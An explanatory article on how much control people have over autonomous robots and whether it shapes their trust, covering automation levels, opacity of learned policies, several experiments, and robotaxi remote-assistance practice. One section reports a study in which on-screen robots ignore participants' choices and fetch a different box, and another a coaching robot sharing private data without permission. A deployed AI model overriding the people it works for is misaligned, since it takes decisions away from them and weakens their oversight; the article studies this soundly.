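# Human control of autonomous robots and trust in systems people cannot inspect

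## What do control, trust and opacity mean when the machine is a robot?

Autonomous robots sense their surroundings, choose among actions and carry them out with some independence from people. Examples include driverless cars, drones, warehouse carriers and the small delivery robots that share the pavement in some cities. All of them still involve people. Someone sets the destination, someone may be watching on a screen, and a pedestrian coming the other way has to guess which side the robot will pass on. Human control covers whatever these people can decide, correct or stop.

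Researchers mainly study whether the amount or kind of control people have over a robot changes how much they trust it, and whether people who cannot see how a robot works still step in at the right moment and do the right thing. The evidence comes from physical robots, vehicles, simulators and online games. Much of the theory is older. Psychologists and engineers developed it for autopilots, ships and factories, and their terms apply fairly well to robots. One important difference is that a robot can do physical damage as soon as it makes a mistake, whereas a wrong figure on a screen has no effect until somebody reads it. There is therefore limited time for an intervention, meaning any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over from a robot.

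### One delivery robot under four kinds of control

For example, a knee-high robot on six wheels might deliver groceries to people's doors. In the simplest arrangement, called teleoperation, a person in an office watches its camera feed and drives it with a joystick. The operator commands every move the robot makes, but she sees only what the cameras send her, a fraction of a second late.

If software also slows the robot near obstacles and steers it slightly away from the kerb, the operator and the robot both contribute to the same movement. Engineers call this shared control. The operator still chooses direction and speed, and she can usually override a correction, unless the builders gave the software priority. But her screen is now harder to interpret. When the robot slows down, the cause may be her own input, a dog that the sensors detected, or a wheel stuck in a drain cover.

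Under supervisory control, the robot drives itself. A person enters an address, watches the robot (and perhaps nine others) and steps in when something looks wrong. She can halt the robot, give it another route or take the joystick. Taking the joystick is a handoff, the transfer of a task from machine to person or from person to machine.

She now makes few decisions, and each depends on knowing what is going on, which is usually called situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) applies her model to robots. Our operator would have to notice a cyclist, understand that the software has classified the cyclist as a lamp post, and expect a collision in two seconds. A supervisor is out of the loop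 when she has lost this awareness, or the skill to act on it, because the machine does the work. The job itself makes this more likely. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described posts that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

A variant called remote assistance has become common. A distant person advises the robot, but the robot keeps control of its own movements. For example, a robot that meets scaffolding stops and sends a picture to the person, who marks a way round. The robot then plans and drives the detour itself.

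No operator watches a fully autonomous robot while it is out. People decide beforehand where it may go and in what weather, and afterwards whether to send it out again. During the trip, only people on the pavement can intervene, by standing in its way or pressing a stop button if it has one. They have no training and did not volunteer for this role, and all they can see is a box on wheels and perhaps a blinking light.

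A robot can operate under several of these arrangements during a single delivery, so calling it "autonomous" usually describes only part of the trip.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have wanted a finer scale than four names. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they did so because people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The levels are condensed below and applied to a delivery robot that has to cross a road.

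| Level | What the computer does | The robot at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves all the deciding to the person | The operator judges the gap in the traffic herself |
| 2–4 | Offers options, and at level 4 puts forward a single one | The screen lists "cross", "wait" and "use the next crossing", or recommends one |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot crosses after her click |
| 6 | Acts unless the person stops it in time | The robot crosses in five seconds unless she presses "stop" |
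| 7 | Acts, then always reports | A message follows every crossing |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | She finds out by opening the log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program selects the event | A message comes only after crossings that the software flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and may leave the person out | The robot crosses, and she may never learn of it |

Up to level 7, the levels differ in who may start the action. From 7 to 9, the machine does the same thing, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out about it. The scale therefore combines authority and information, although a person can have one without the other. An operator may be able to veto a manoeuvre but have no information to help her decide whether to do so, or she may follow every detail of a manoeuvre that she has no power to stop.

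Critics also complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though the textbook points out that Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to. A more serious weakness is that a single scale assigns one level to the whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level. Information acquisition is the gathering and filtering of data, which for our robot means pointing the cameras and picking out what moves. Information analysis combines the data into an assessment, such as that a shape is a child who will reach the kerb in three seconds. Action selection is the decision to wait or go, and action implementation carries out that decision, for example by turning the wheels.

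The four stages can be used to describe differences between machines that the ladder does not clearly distinguish. A robot that outlines every pedestrian on the operator's screen but leaves the driving to her is highly automated in the first two stages and not automated in the last two. An emergency brake is highly automated in all four stages, but only for one narrow hazard. The person does not always lose the control that the machine gains. An operator with an emergency brake still picks the route and has some protection against her own slow reactions.

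Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean both how many stages a machine covers and how much authority it has within each. This measure can rank some pairs of robots but not others. If one robot analyses the whole scene but never proposes an action, and another does little analysis but suggests when to cross, there is no common unit for deciding which is more automated. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely taking work away from them. A higher degree of automation tends to help while the machine works and to hurt when it fails.

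### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many later studies of robots take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of older automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. A customer waiting for a bag of crisps is barely vulnerable because she has almost nothing at stake, whereas a blind pedestrian in the robot's path has a great deal at stake. When people have nothing at stake, a high trust rating may reflect liking or curiosity rather than trust.

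Reliance is what the person does, such as letting the robot cross or following its advice. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as parts of a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Our operator believes that the robot has managed this junction many times, feels confident about it, and means to let it cross. She may still take the joystick because her manager is standing behind her. Lee and See also mention more ordinary obstacles, such as having too little time to switch the automation on, or needing more effort to switch it on than the automation saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill also matter.

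Other scholars put trust at a different point on the chain. The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Lee and See quote this definition as the most widely used. Read strictly, it means that trust cannot depend on control, so someone who accepts a robot only because she can stop it at any moment trusts the stop button rather than the robot. Lee and See's own definition, which is used here, leaves more room for control. The disagreement explains why people who agree about the facts can give different answers about whether control raises trust.

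Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. Lee and See plot trust against the machine's capability, which their diagram equates with trustworthiness. But their review also lists the machine's process and purpose as bases of trust, and a capable robot can serve a purpose that makes it less trustworthy. For example, a delivery robot might steer very well but send footage of every doorstep to an advertiser.

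Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds the robot's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"). Suppose a robot crosses a road safely in 999 of 1,000 attempts when it is dry and in 950 when it rains, and the operator always expects 999. Her trust is calibrated on dry days, but in the rain she overtrusts the robot by a wide margin. Her trust lacks specificity, which is Lee and See's word for trust that attaches to particular functions or occasions. Resolution is their word for the degree to which trust rises and falls with capability. An operator who trusts an excellent robot and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution, even if her average level of trust is right.

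Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. In 1995 its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours while the crew did nothing, until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills as a case of too little trust. Some operators there, whom Shoshana Zuboff described in a 1988 book, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both are older cases involving automation other than robots, and in both we know only how people behaved. We can reasonably infer that the crew trusted too much and the mill workers too little, but a crew can also fail to keep watch because it is tired, and a worker can refuse a controller he trusts because he fears for his job.

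### Measuring trust

That gap between conduct and attitude also appears in the experiments. Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Nine used questions written for the particular study, seven used validated questionnaires, and eight combined several methods, such as questionnaires before and after a task together with measures of behaviour. Ten of the 34 did not define trust. The preprint is carelessly edited, and some of its percentages do not match its counts, so these numbers are rough.

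The Human-Computer Trust Scale is a validated questionnaire in which respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 5. The statements concern the system's competence, its benevolence, the risk of using it, and the legal or physical safeguards behind it. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) studied what a given score means. They showed short videos to people online, 711 of whom judged police facial recognition and 227 biometric payment; neither system was a robot. Respondents filled in the scale and also picked one of seven descriptions of their trust. Neighbouring descriptions did not always go with reliably different scores, so the researchers had to merge the seven into four. People seem to distinguish fewer levels of their own trust than the scale measures.

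Beltrão and her co-authors then treat the top answer, "I trust it completely", as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a useful warning to designers who chase high scores, but it goes beyond the data. Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its capability justifies, so complete trust in a machine that never fails would not be overtrust. The study measured trust but not capability.

Money games measure trust by how much money a participant hands to a robot partner. The experimenter gives her a small sum to draw from, and the robot may return more than it received or keep everything. Because she can lose money, this measure comes closer to the vulnerability in the definition, at least for stakes of a few coins, but it also depends on how much she likes to gamble.

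Researchers using the remaining approach record how often a person takes control from the robot, how early, and whether the robot was in fact about to fail. Takeovers are the behaviour that matters on the street, but they reveal attitudes least directly. An operator might give the robot the highest score on a trust questionnaire and still take over at every junction because her employer would blame her for an accident. Another might have no faith in the robot but never take over because she is supervising ten of them. The first would rank as more trusting on the questionnaire and the second by takeover count, even though both measures work as intended. A report that some form of control "increased trust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure changed.

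### How a learned policy moves a robot

The four-stage scheme suits a machine with separate parts, such as one program that detects objects and another that plans a path. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on data to turn what the robot senses into actions. A prominent current design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and produces movement.

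Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and is told to put the bag on the top step. The builders of such a model usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from a huge stock of pictures and text and can answer questions about a photograph. The network turns patches of the image and pieces of words into lists of numbers, which it combines layer by layer. At this point it can connect the word "bag" with the look of a bag, but it can't yet connect either of them with a motor.

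That connection comes largely from demonstrations. People guide robot arms through tasks many times, often by teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions and the person's next movement. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, which can number in the billions, until its output comes close to what the demonstrators did. Some builders then add trial-and-error practice, with a numerical reward for success.

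In use, the network receives the latest images, the instruction and usually the arm's current position. It then computes a short movement, specifying how far to shift the hand, how to turn it and whether to close the gripper. There are two common ways to do this. In one, the builders divide the range of each movement into small steps and give each step a code, and the network produces a sequence of codes much as a chatbot produces a sequence of words. In the other, the network starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth path. Ordinary motor controllers carry out the movement, the cameras send new images, and the cycle repeats. If somebody moves the bag, the next images show its new position and the next movement can follow it.

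Human control is harder when the four stages run together. In a robot with separate programs, a designer can insert a person between analysis and action selection, after the software has listed the objects it detected but before it has chosen what to do. A network that goes straight from image to movement has no such point unless its builders create one. Some builders have one model write out the next subtask in words, such as "grasp the handles", and another turn those words and the images into movement. A supervisor can read the subtask and veto it, but she cannot learn from it why the hand is coming in from the left or how hard it will squeeze.

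### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is a person's inability to tell what the robot is doing, why, or what it will do next. Transparency is information, from a display or from the robot's own behaviour, that reduces opacity. Alonso and de la Puente, who reviewed the uses of "transparency" in robotics, call the word "suitcase-like" because people have packed so many meanings into it. Two of those meanings nearly contradict each other. In teleoperation, a transparent system is one the operator does not feel at all, as if her own hands were at the far end. In supervisory control, it is one whose workings she can follow, which is the sense that matters for opacity.

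Sometimes a robot is opaque only because it does not show its state. If it stops in the middle of the pavement, for example, a passer-by cannot tell whether it is waiting for him, has lost its connection or has run out of battery. The robot's software has this information, and a light or a short message would convey it. Such displays may not help people intervene better, however, so their effect has to be tested by experiment.

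In other cases someone has hidden the reasons for the robot's behavior. A company may know how much room its robots leave for a pedestrian and keep the figure from competitors or lawyers. A designer may also leave the confidence values off the operator's screen simply to keep it readable. People inside the company could explain the robot's behavior in these cases, and whether outsiders find out depends on law, contracts and the company's willingness to tell them.

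When a robot runs on a learned policy, there may be nobody who can explain why it swerved. The engineers can replay the recording of a trip, change one detail in the images and see whether the movement changes. They can also count failures over thousands of runs. But they cannot open the network and find the rule that made the robot swerve, because training left behind weights and no written rule. A maker can add a second system that explains the swerve in fluent English, but that explanation comes from a separate computation, so someone has to check that it matches what the first one did.

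These causes combine in a single machine, and they affect people differently. Alonso and de la Puente describe a standards effort that separates the needs of users, certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the public, and they report a proposal to fit robots with a recorder like an aircraft's black box. A recorder can help an investigator months later, but not an operator who has two seconds to decide.

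The operator may not need the robot's reasons. People can know what a robot is doing, why it is doing it or what it will do next, and they often know one without the others. Regular customers can predict to the metre where the robot will stop at their gate without knowing how it finds the gate. To brake in time, the operator mainly needs to predict its next movement. She does need the reasons when the robot does something odd that might be right, such as halting in front of what looks to her like an empty road.

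## Do people trust a robot more when they can control it?

In experiments, people have sometimes trusted a robot more when it took control away from them, as long as they gained something by it. Having control can also increase trust, because a person who can stop a delivery robot has less to lose from its mistakes, and one who steers it does not have to guess what it will do next. But steering takes effort, and someone who sees the street through a shaky camera may steer worse than the software.

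### Robots that disobey

In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) studied this question using a game in four online experiments. Participants chose a box for an on-screen robot to collect, and each box was worth a specific number of points. The researchers described some of the robots as autonomous, and these could ignore the participant's choice and fetch a different box.

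A robot with what the researchers call helpful autonomy fetched a box that was better for the player than the one she had picked. A robot with same-outcome autonomy fetched a different box of equal value. If a player picked a box worth 10 points, the helpful robot might bring her one worth 15, while the same-outcome robot would bring her another box worth 10. Both robots overruled her, so any difference in how much players trusted them should come from the benefit rather than the disobedience. The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random. The last two left these out and used two helpful robots, one that disobeyed to win extra points and one that disobeyed to avoid a loss.

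Afterwards the players took part in a trust game, which measures trust by how much money a person gives a partner. The rules vary between versions. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, an online experiment with another group of people, the experimenter would triple whatever the player gave. A player who gave $500 of an imaginary $1,000 would gain money only if her partner returned more than $500 of the resulting $1,500.

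Players generally trusted the helpful robots more than the same-outcome robot. The exception was when the robot was supposed to avoid losses but did so unreliably. That makes sense, since a player who gives up her choice for protection gains little if the protection often fails.

The researchers also asked players how much control they felt they had. This feeling is close to what psychologists call the sense of agency. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) define the sense of agency as the perceived relationship between our own actions and external events, and conclude that people feel less of it when they credit a robot with intentions. Felt control can differ from actual control. For example, a pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing may feel that she changed the lights even if they run on a timer.

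In the box game, trust had little relationship to felt control. The study's *Supplementary Materials S3* (2026) list 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the helpful robot in the first experiment is 0.07. Only two of the 14 are statistically significant, both for same-outcome robots. However, 11 are positive, and judging by the p-values, each experiment had only about 40 players, too few to detect a weak relationship reliably. The results are therefore evidence against a strong link between felt control and trust, but a weak one may exist.

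The same correlations suggest why the link is weak. Players who felt in control of one autonomous robot usually felt in control of the others. In the third experiment, the correlation between felt control over the two helpful robots was 0.85. But only two of the 18 correlations between trust in one robot and trust in another were significant. Felt control seems to have depended a good deal on the player, or on how she used the rating scale, whereas trust depended more on what each robot had done. This is only a plausible reading, because a noisy measure of trust would produce a similar pattern. The pattern does make it less likely that the trust game merely measured a taste for gambling, because a keen gambler would have given money to every robot.

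Trust correlated more often with a sense of joint agency, the feeling of having acted together with the robot. The researchers measured this in the first two experiments, and four of its eight correlations with trust were significant. But players' ratings of joint agency with the helpful robots, and of how cooperative those robots were, fell into two clusters. Some players apparently saw the robots as good partners, while others found them unresponsive.

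How much control players felt over a robot also changed with the other robots in the experiment. In the first two experiments, players felt more in control with the same-outcome robot than with the helpful one, and in the last two it was the other way round. Woźniak and his co-authors conclude that felt control depends on the setting as well as on the robot's autonomy. This makes felt control hard to treat as a fixed property of a design.

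Nobody in these experiments could get hurt, and participants could easily tell from the points whether a robot had helped. The operator from the previous section has a harder task, because if her delivery robot refuses to turn left, she may never find out whether turning left would have been safe.

### Letting a robot arm do the steering

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a study of shared control with a physical robot, *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*. They asked 24 people to teleoperate a robot arm in the next room. Participants watched a virtual image of the arm on a screen and used a handle to make its tip follow a moving marker along a curved path for ten seconds. At the same time, they tapped a rhythm on a keyboard, which provided one measure of how much attention the steering took.

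The arm followed a weighted average of two commands:

u = γu<sub>r</sub> + (1 − γ)u<sub>h</sub>

Here u<sub>r</sub> is the position the robot's controller commands, u<sub>h</sub> is the position the person commands with the handle, and γ is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. In the low-autonomy condition γ was 0 or 0.2, and in the high-autonomy condition it was 0.6 or 0.8. The robot's controller always commanded the correct point on the path. If a participant's hand is 5 cm off, the combined command is 4 cm off when γ is 0.2 and 1 cm off when γ is 0.8.

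Participants noticed the difference in autonomy, although nobody told them which level they had. At the high level, they followed the path more accurately and reported more trust in the robot, both on a questionnaire and on a single question. They also said the task took less mental effort, but neither their tapping nor their pupil size clearly differed.

The result is hard to interpret because the robot became more accurate as it gained autonomy. A higher γ gave more weight to a controller that already had the answer. Trust fell as the tracking error grew (the correlation was −0.56), which is consistent with participants judging accuracy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been more comfortable with better performance. Their choice of questionnaire items makes this more likely, because they kept only those about the robot's capacity, such as its reliability, and left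 out those about moral trust.

If the controller made mistakes, the operator would have to make larger corrections at higher values of γ. Suppose the controller aimed for a point 5 cm to the left of the path. With γ at 0.8, the operator would have to move her command 20 cm to the right of the path to cancel the error, but with γ at 0.2, a little over 1 cm would be enough. Pan and his co-authors suggest repeating the experiment with a less skilled robot, which could show how much people trust the high-autonomy arm after having to correct its errors.

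Full control is not always useful, however. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) points out that robotic arms that help people with everyday tasks are hard to operate because they can often move in more ways than the joystick that steers them. To pick up a cup, a user might have to steer the hand sideways, switch modes, tilt it, and switch back. Even though she controls every movement, she may still fail to get a drink. Software that takes over some of these movements reduces her control over the arm but gives her more control over whether she drinks.

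Such help may also make people feel less responsible, which a trust score does not measure. Woźniak's summary of his research, *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, describes a 2024 experiment in which people teleoperated a real humanoid robot that gave them different amounts of assistance. The assistance made them more efficient, but the more the robot did by itself, the less responsible they felt for the outcome. That could be a problem for supervisors, who need to feel responsible enough to step in.

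### Which decisions people want to keep

People may also want control for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality of a task*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) invited 50 people to their university's robot research house, where a wheeled robot with a tray and a tablet helped them with four tasks. Each participant did every task twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once directing it themselves. The robot navigated on its own, but an experimenter in another room controlled its messages, tray and dance moves.

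In one task the participant needed a blood test. The robot either booked a free slot from her diary or showed her the free slots and let her choose. Of the 50 participants, 84% preferred to choose for themselves, and people felt infantilised when the robot chose for them. When they built a Lego figure, 78% preferred to ask for the next instruction rather than let the robot decide when they were ready for it. For dancing, 48% preferred a robot that copied their steps, 26% preferred one that answered with its own, and the rest were unsure.

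Carrying biscuits to the living room gave the opposite result. Here the robot either set off as soon as the participant had loaded its tray, or waited for her to guide it with commands such as "left" and "stop". Participants felt more in control when they gave the commands, yet 78% preferred the robot to drive itself. Many said that this was faster and took less effort. (One passage of the article swaps the two versions, but the abstract and the detailed results agree on this one.)

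The stakes of the tasks do not explain the difference. Participants rated how critical each task was, and the appointment and the biscuits both received a median of 4 out of 5. The biscuits presumably scored this high because a host cannot serve biscuits that have been on the floor. These ratings did not predict which version of a task participants preferred. Chanseau and colleagues suggest that people find it more tedious to micromanage a physical task than a mental one. The related thesis *How People's Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction* likewise concludes that people prefer to give instructions for mental tasks, whatever the stakes.

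Another explanation is that the two robots made different kinds of decisions. The robot that booked the appointment decided when the participant would have her blood test, which affects the rest of her day, while the robot that carried the biscuits chose only how to reach a place she had already agreed to. One participant said he wanted the biscuits on a different table, so for him the destination was not yet settled. People may want to choose the goal themselves but be glad to let the robot choose how to reach it. With only four tasks, the study cannot distinguish this explanation from the one about tedium.

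These results concern which version participants preferred and how much control they felt they had. The researchers did not compare trust between the two versions. A participant could trust the robot completely to find a free slot and still resent it for not asking.

### Permission and small adjustments

*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) linked control to higher trust, though the control was over information rather than movement. In this online study, 200 people watched short videos of a coaching session in which an animated robot passed data from the client's activity tracker to a human coach. Some of the data were quite private. For example, the robot inferred that a calendar entry for a "date night" might indicate sex.

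The researchers varied how fully the robot explained beforehand what it had inferred, whether it asked the client's permission to share this, and whether it spoke up in the session without a prompt from the coach. They used four of the eight possible combinations, and every participant saw all four. The table gives the mean trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot's explanation | Robot asks permission | Robot speaks unprompted | Mean trust |
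|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | No | Yes | 3.96 |
| Full | No | No | 4.10 |
| Brief | Yes | No | 4.46 |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 4.81 |

People trusted the robot about 0.6 points more on average when it asked permission. Ratings of how appropriately it handled privacy rose much more, from 2.77 and 2.94 without permission to 4.17 and 4.75 with it. A full explanation without permission did not significantly change the privacy ratings, which suggests that hearing exactly what a robot is about to reveal does not reassure people much if they cannot prevent it.

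Using half of the combinations kept the study short but made its results less certain. In one video with permission, the robot explained little and waited, and in the other it explained fully and spoke up. In the videos without permission, it explained little but spoke up, or explained fully but waited. The higher trust could therefore come from how explanation and initiative were paired rather than from the permission. This seems unlikely because the permission bears so directly on privacy, but the design cannot rule it out.

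The control was also slight. The client in the script approved everything, so her permission did not change what the coach heard. The participants watched her receive this control and had none themselves. They were probably responding to her chance to refuse. That chance may matter more when the robot could be working for somebody else, and here 97 participants thought it belonged to the coach and 86 thought it belonged to a third party. Permission protects the client against a robot that works well but serves another person's purposes, a problem that counting its errors would not reveal.

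The best-known evidence that a little control helps comes from forecasting software. People often reject a statistical model once they know it makes errors, even when they make bigger ones themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to forecast outcomes such as students' test scores, and let them use either their own forecasts or a model's. Participants were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to their willingness to use the model.

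This finding is mainly about reliance, since the researchers counted who chose the model. But in one experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, so their attitude changed too. Letting customers move a delivery robot's drop-off point by half a metre would be roughly equivalent, and might well make them more willing to use the robot. However, it would not help anyone stop the robot for a cyclist, and the forecasters had time to consider each number before it had any effect.

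### Trusting a machine and checking it anyway

Researchers have also asked whether people who trust a machine are willing to give up control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) describe an online study of 56 people from a technical university. The study was about multimodal AI, which handles pictures and video as well as text, rather than robots. Participants watched a short video, read an AI system's supposed answer to a question about it, and rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

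Over 392 trials, participants chose to check the result in 59%, reject the help in 29%, and delegate fully in 12%. Even when trust was high, at 3 or 4, they kept control in 172 of 217 trials (79%). In most of these they chose to check the result, but in 26 they rejected the help. When trust was at the top of the scale, they still chose to check in 37 of 64 trials.

Trust seems to have been nearly necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient. Participants chose full delegation after 45 of the 217 high-trust trials but only 3 of the 175 others. A participant's odds of choosing a more hands-off option were also about 15 times higher when their trust was one point above their own average.

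The participants were mostly computer science and engineering students, who may check more than other people do. More importantly, they were only stating what they intended to do in a future task, so they didn't have to do any checking. A person supervising ten robots has to take attention away from nine of them to check the other, and she may check much less than she intends to. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording what people actually hand over, inspect and take back while they work.

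### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate actual control from felt control. Pan et al. changed how much of the arm's movement came from the person, while Woźniak et al. compared how much control players felt with whom they trusted. Actual and felt control can move in opposite directions. An operator may feel very skilled when the robot arm follows the path well at γ = 0.8, although her hand supplies only a fifth of the command. So a weak correlation between felt control and trust does not show that a real stop button has no effect on trust.

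Trust also depends on what the robot does with its independence. In both experiments, people put more trust in the robots that did more for them, but a robot that protected players from losses unreliably did not gain this extra trust. We should therefore expect trust to fall if a robot takes over a task it does badly. The box game is better evidence for this than the arm experiment, because only the box game compared a helpful robot with one that disobeyed for no purpose.

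The stakes probably matter too, but the evidence is thin. In the box game, people risked points. The household study could not include anything dangerous, or even replace the biscuits with glasses, because the university's ethics committee forbids experiments that might endanger participants. A person who is happy to let a robot carry biscuits by itself might insist on a stop button if it carried boiling water. None of these studies compared a good robot and a bad one at both low and high stakes, so we cannot tell how much people's wish for control depends on danger and how much on doubts about the robot.

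Some of the studies measured trust and others measured reliance, and control can change one without changing the other. A customer who refuses a fully automatic delivery robot may accept the same robot once she has a button to stop it, even if she trusts it no more than before, because the button makes trust less necessary.

The way control changes hands may also have an effect. A study of Army aviators, for example, distinguished handoffs the aviators chose from handoffs the system forced on them. A customer may feel differently again if a stranger in a control room is controlling the robot.

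Designers should aim for calibrated trust, since more trust is an improvement only where people trust the machine too little. The forecasters tended to reject a model that would have helped them, so letting them adjust it brought their reliance closer to what its accuracy justified. If an operator already trusts her robot too much, a stop button may make her feel safer, but the robot still makes as many mistakes as before, and the button prevents harm only if she notices a mistake and reacts in time.

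## Does it matter who holds the controls, and whether the user knows?

A passenger in a driverless taxi controls little except the destination, but someone she cannot see may be able to influence the car from a distant office. He can make the ride safer without making her trust it more if she doesn't know he exists. But she may trust the car too much if she imagines that he is watching the road for her.

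### How a robotaxi asks for help

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Nearly all described remote assistance rather than teleoperation. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its assistants to the dispatchers who support human truckers. An Aurora truck acts on their advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

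According to Waymo's letter, when a car needs help, for example because a parked van blocks its lane, its software sends a request, and the company's system assigns it to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant reviews the scene and replies, and might suggest a path around the van. The car then checks the path against its current sensor data and follows it, delays, or doesn't take it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. After each request, the assistant returns to a pool, and the next request they take may come from a different car.

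Waymo says that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the assistant answers. Some requests don't involve driving, such as asking an assistant to check whether the cabin is clean.

The arrangement reverses level 5 of the ladder of automation, where the person makes the final decision. Assistants at May Mobility, another of the seven companies, also approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but the vehicle can still reject or postpone them after approval.

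Delays are much more dangerous when people teleoperate cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving unsafe. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time.

Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The senator's office considers the difference a safety risk, but an assistant who needs several seconds to read and answer a question adds far more delay than that. The scene can change during those seconds wherever the assistant sits, so it matters a great deal whether the car can recognise advice that has become wrong.

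### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed

The table compares the two companies' letters, which date from February and March 2026. The companies supplied all the figures themselves.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | About 70 on duty at any time | No figure |
| Vehicles | Over 3,000 | No figure |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Who normally controls the car | The car, which can reject advice | The car, though assistants may change its path when it asks for help |
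| Moving the car remotely | An assistant can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | An assistant can take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. Only this team may use the 2 mph tool, which moves a stopped car off a fast road at fixed steering angles. Waymo said nobody had ever used it outside training. The company can therefore say it has no remote drivers, although using the tool is close to remote driving.

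Tesla's assistants can cross that boundary and control a car directly. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort after all other options have failed, which lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, or change its destination. The letter doesn't give the size of the fleet, but *Not So Autonomous*, an article in the trade publication eWeek, puts it at roughly 50 cars, most of them with a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Because most of the cars already have an employee on board, Tesla's remote staff have a different job from Waymo's.

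None of the seven companies would say how often their assistants intervene. Waymo also said its ratio of assistants to vehicles was confidential, but the same letter and the company's public statement, *Advice, not control* (2026), each contain both numbers needed to estimate it.

### Forty-three cars per assistant

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants, there are about 43 vehicles per assistant. The number in service per assistant is probably lower, since some vehicles will be charging or under repair. But the 70 include the senior team, and not everyone can answer every type of question.

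A ratio like this can work well as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds (an assumption, because Waymo gives no precise figure). Seventy assistants can then handle 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour, 100 arrive every minute, and most cars get an answer quickly. If they each send four an hour, 200 arrive every minute, and the queue initially grows by 60 a minute. If all 3,000 sent a request at once, the last would wait more than 21 minutes for an answer.

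A power cut can turn off the traffic lights across a whole district, causing many cars to request help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a company representative later told city supervisors that the system handled the early stages but became overloaded as the blackout continued into the evening.

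In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand, according to a summary of the supervisors' March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The full effect on emergency response may never be known, as San Francisco told state regulators that its records could not give a comprehensive view of it.

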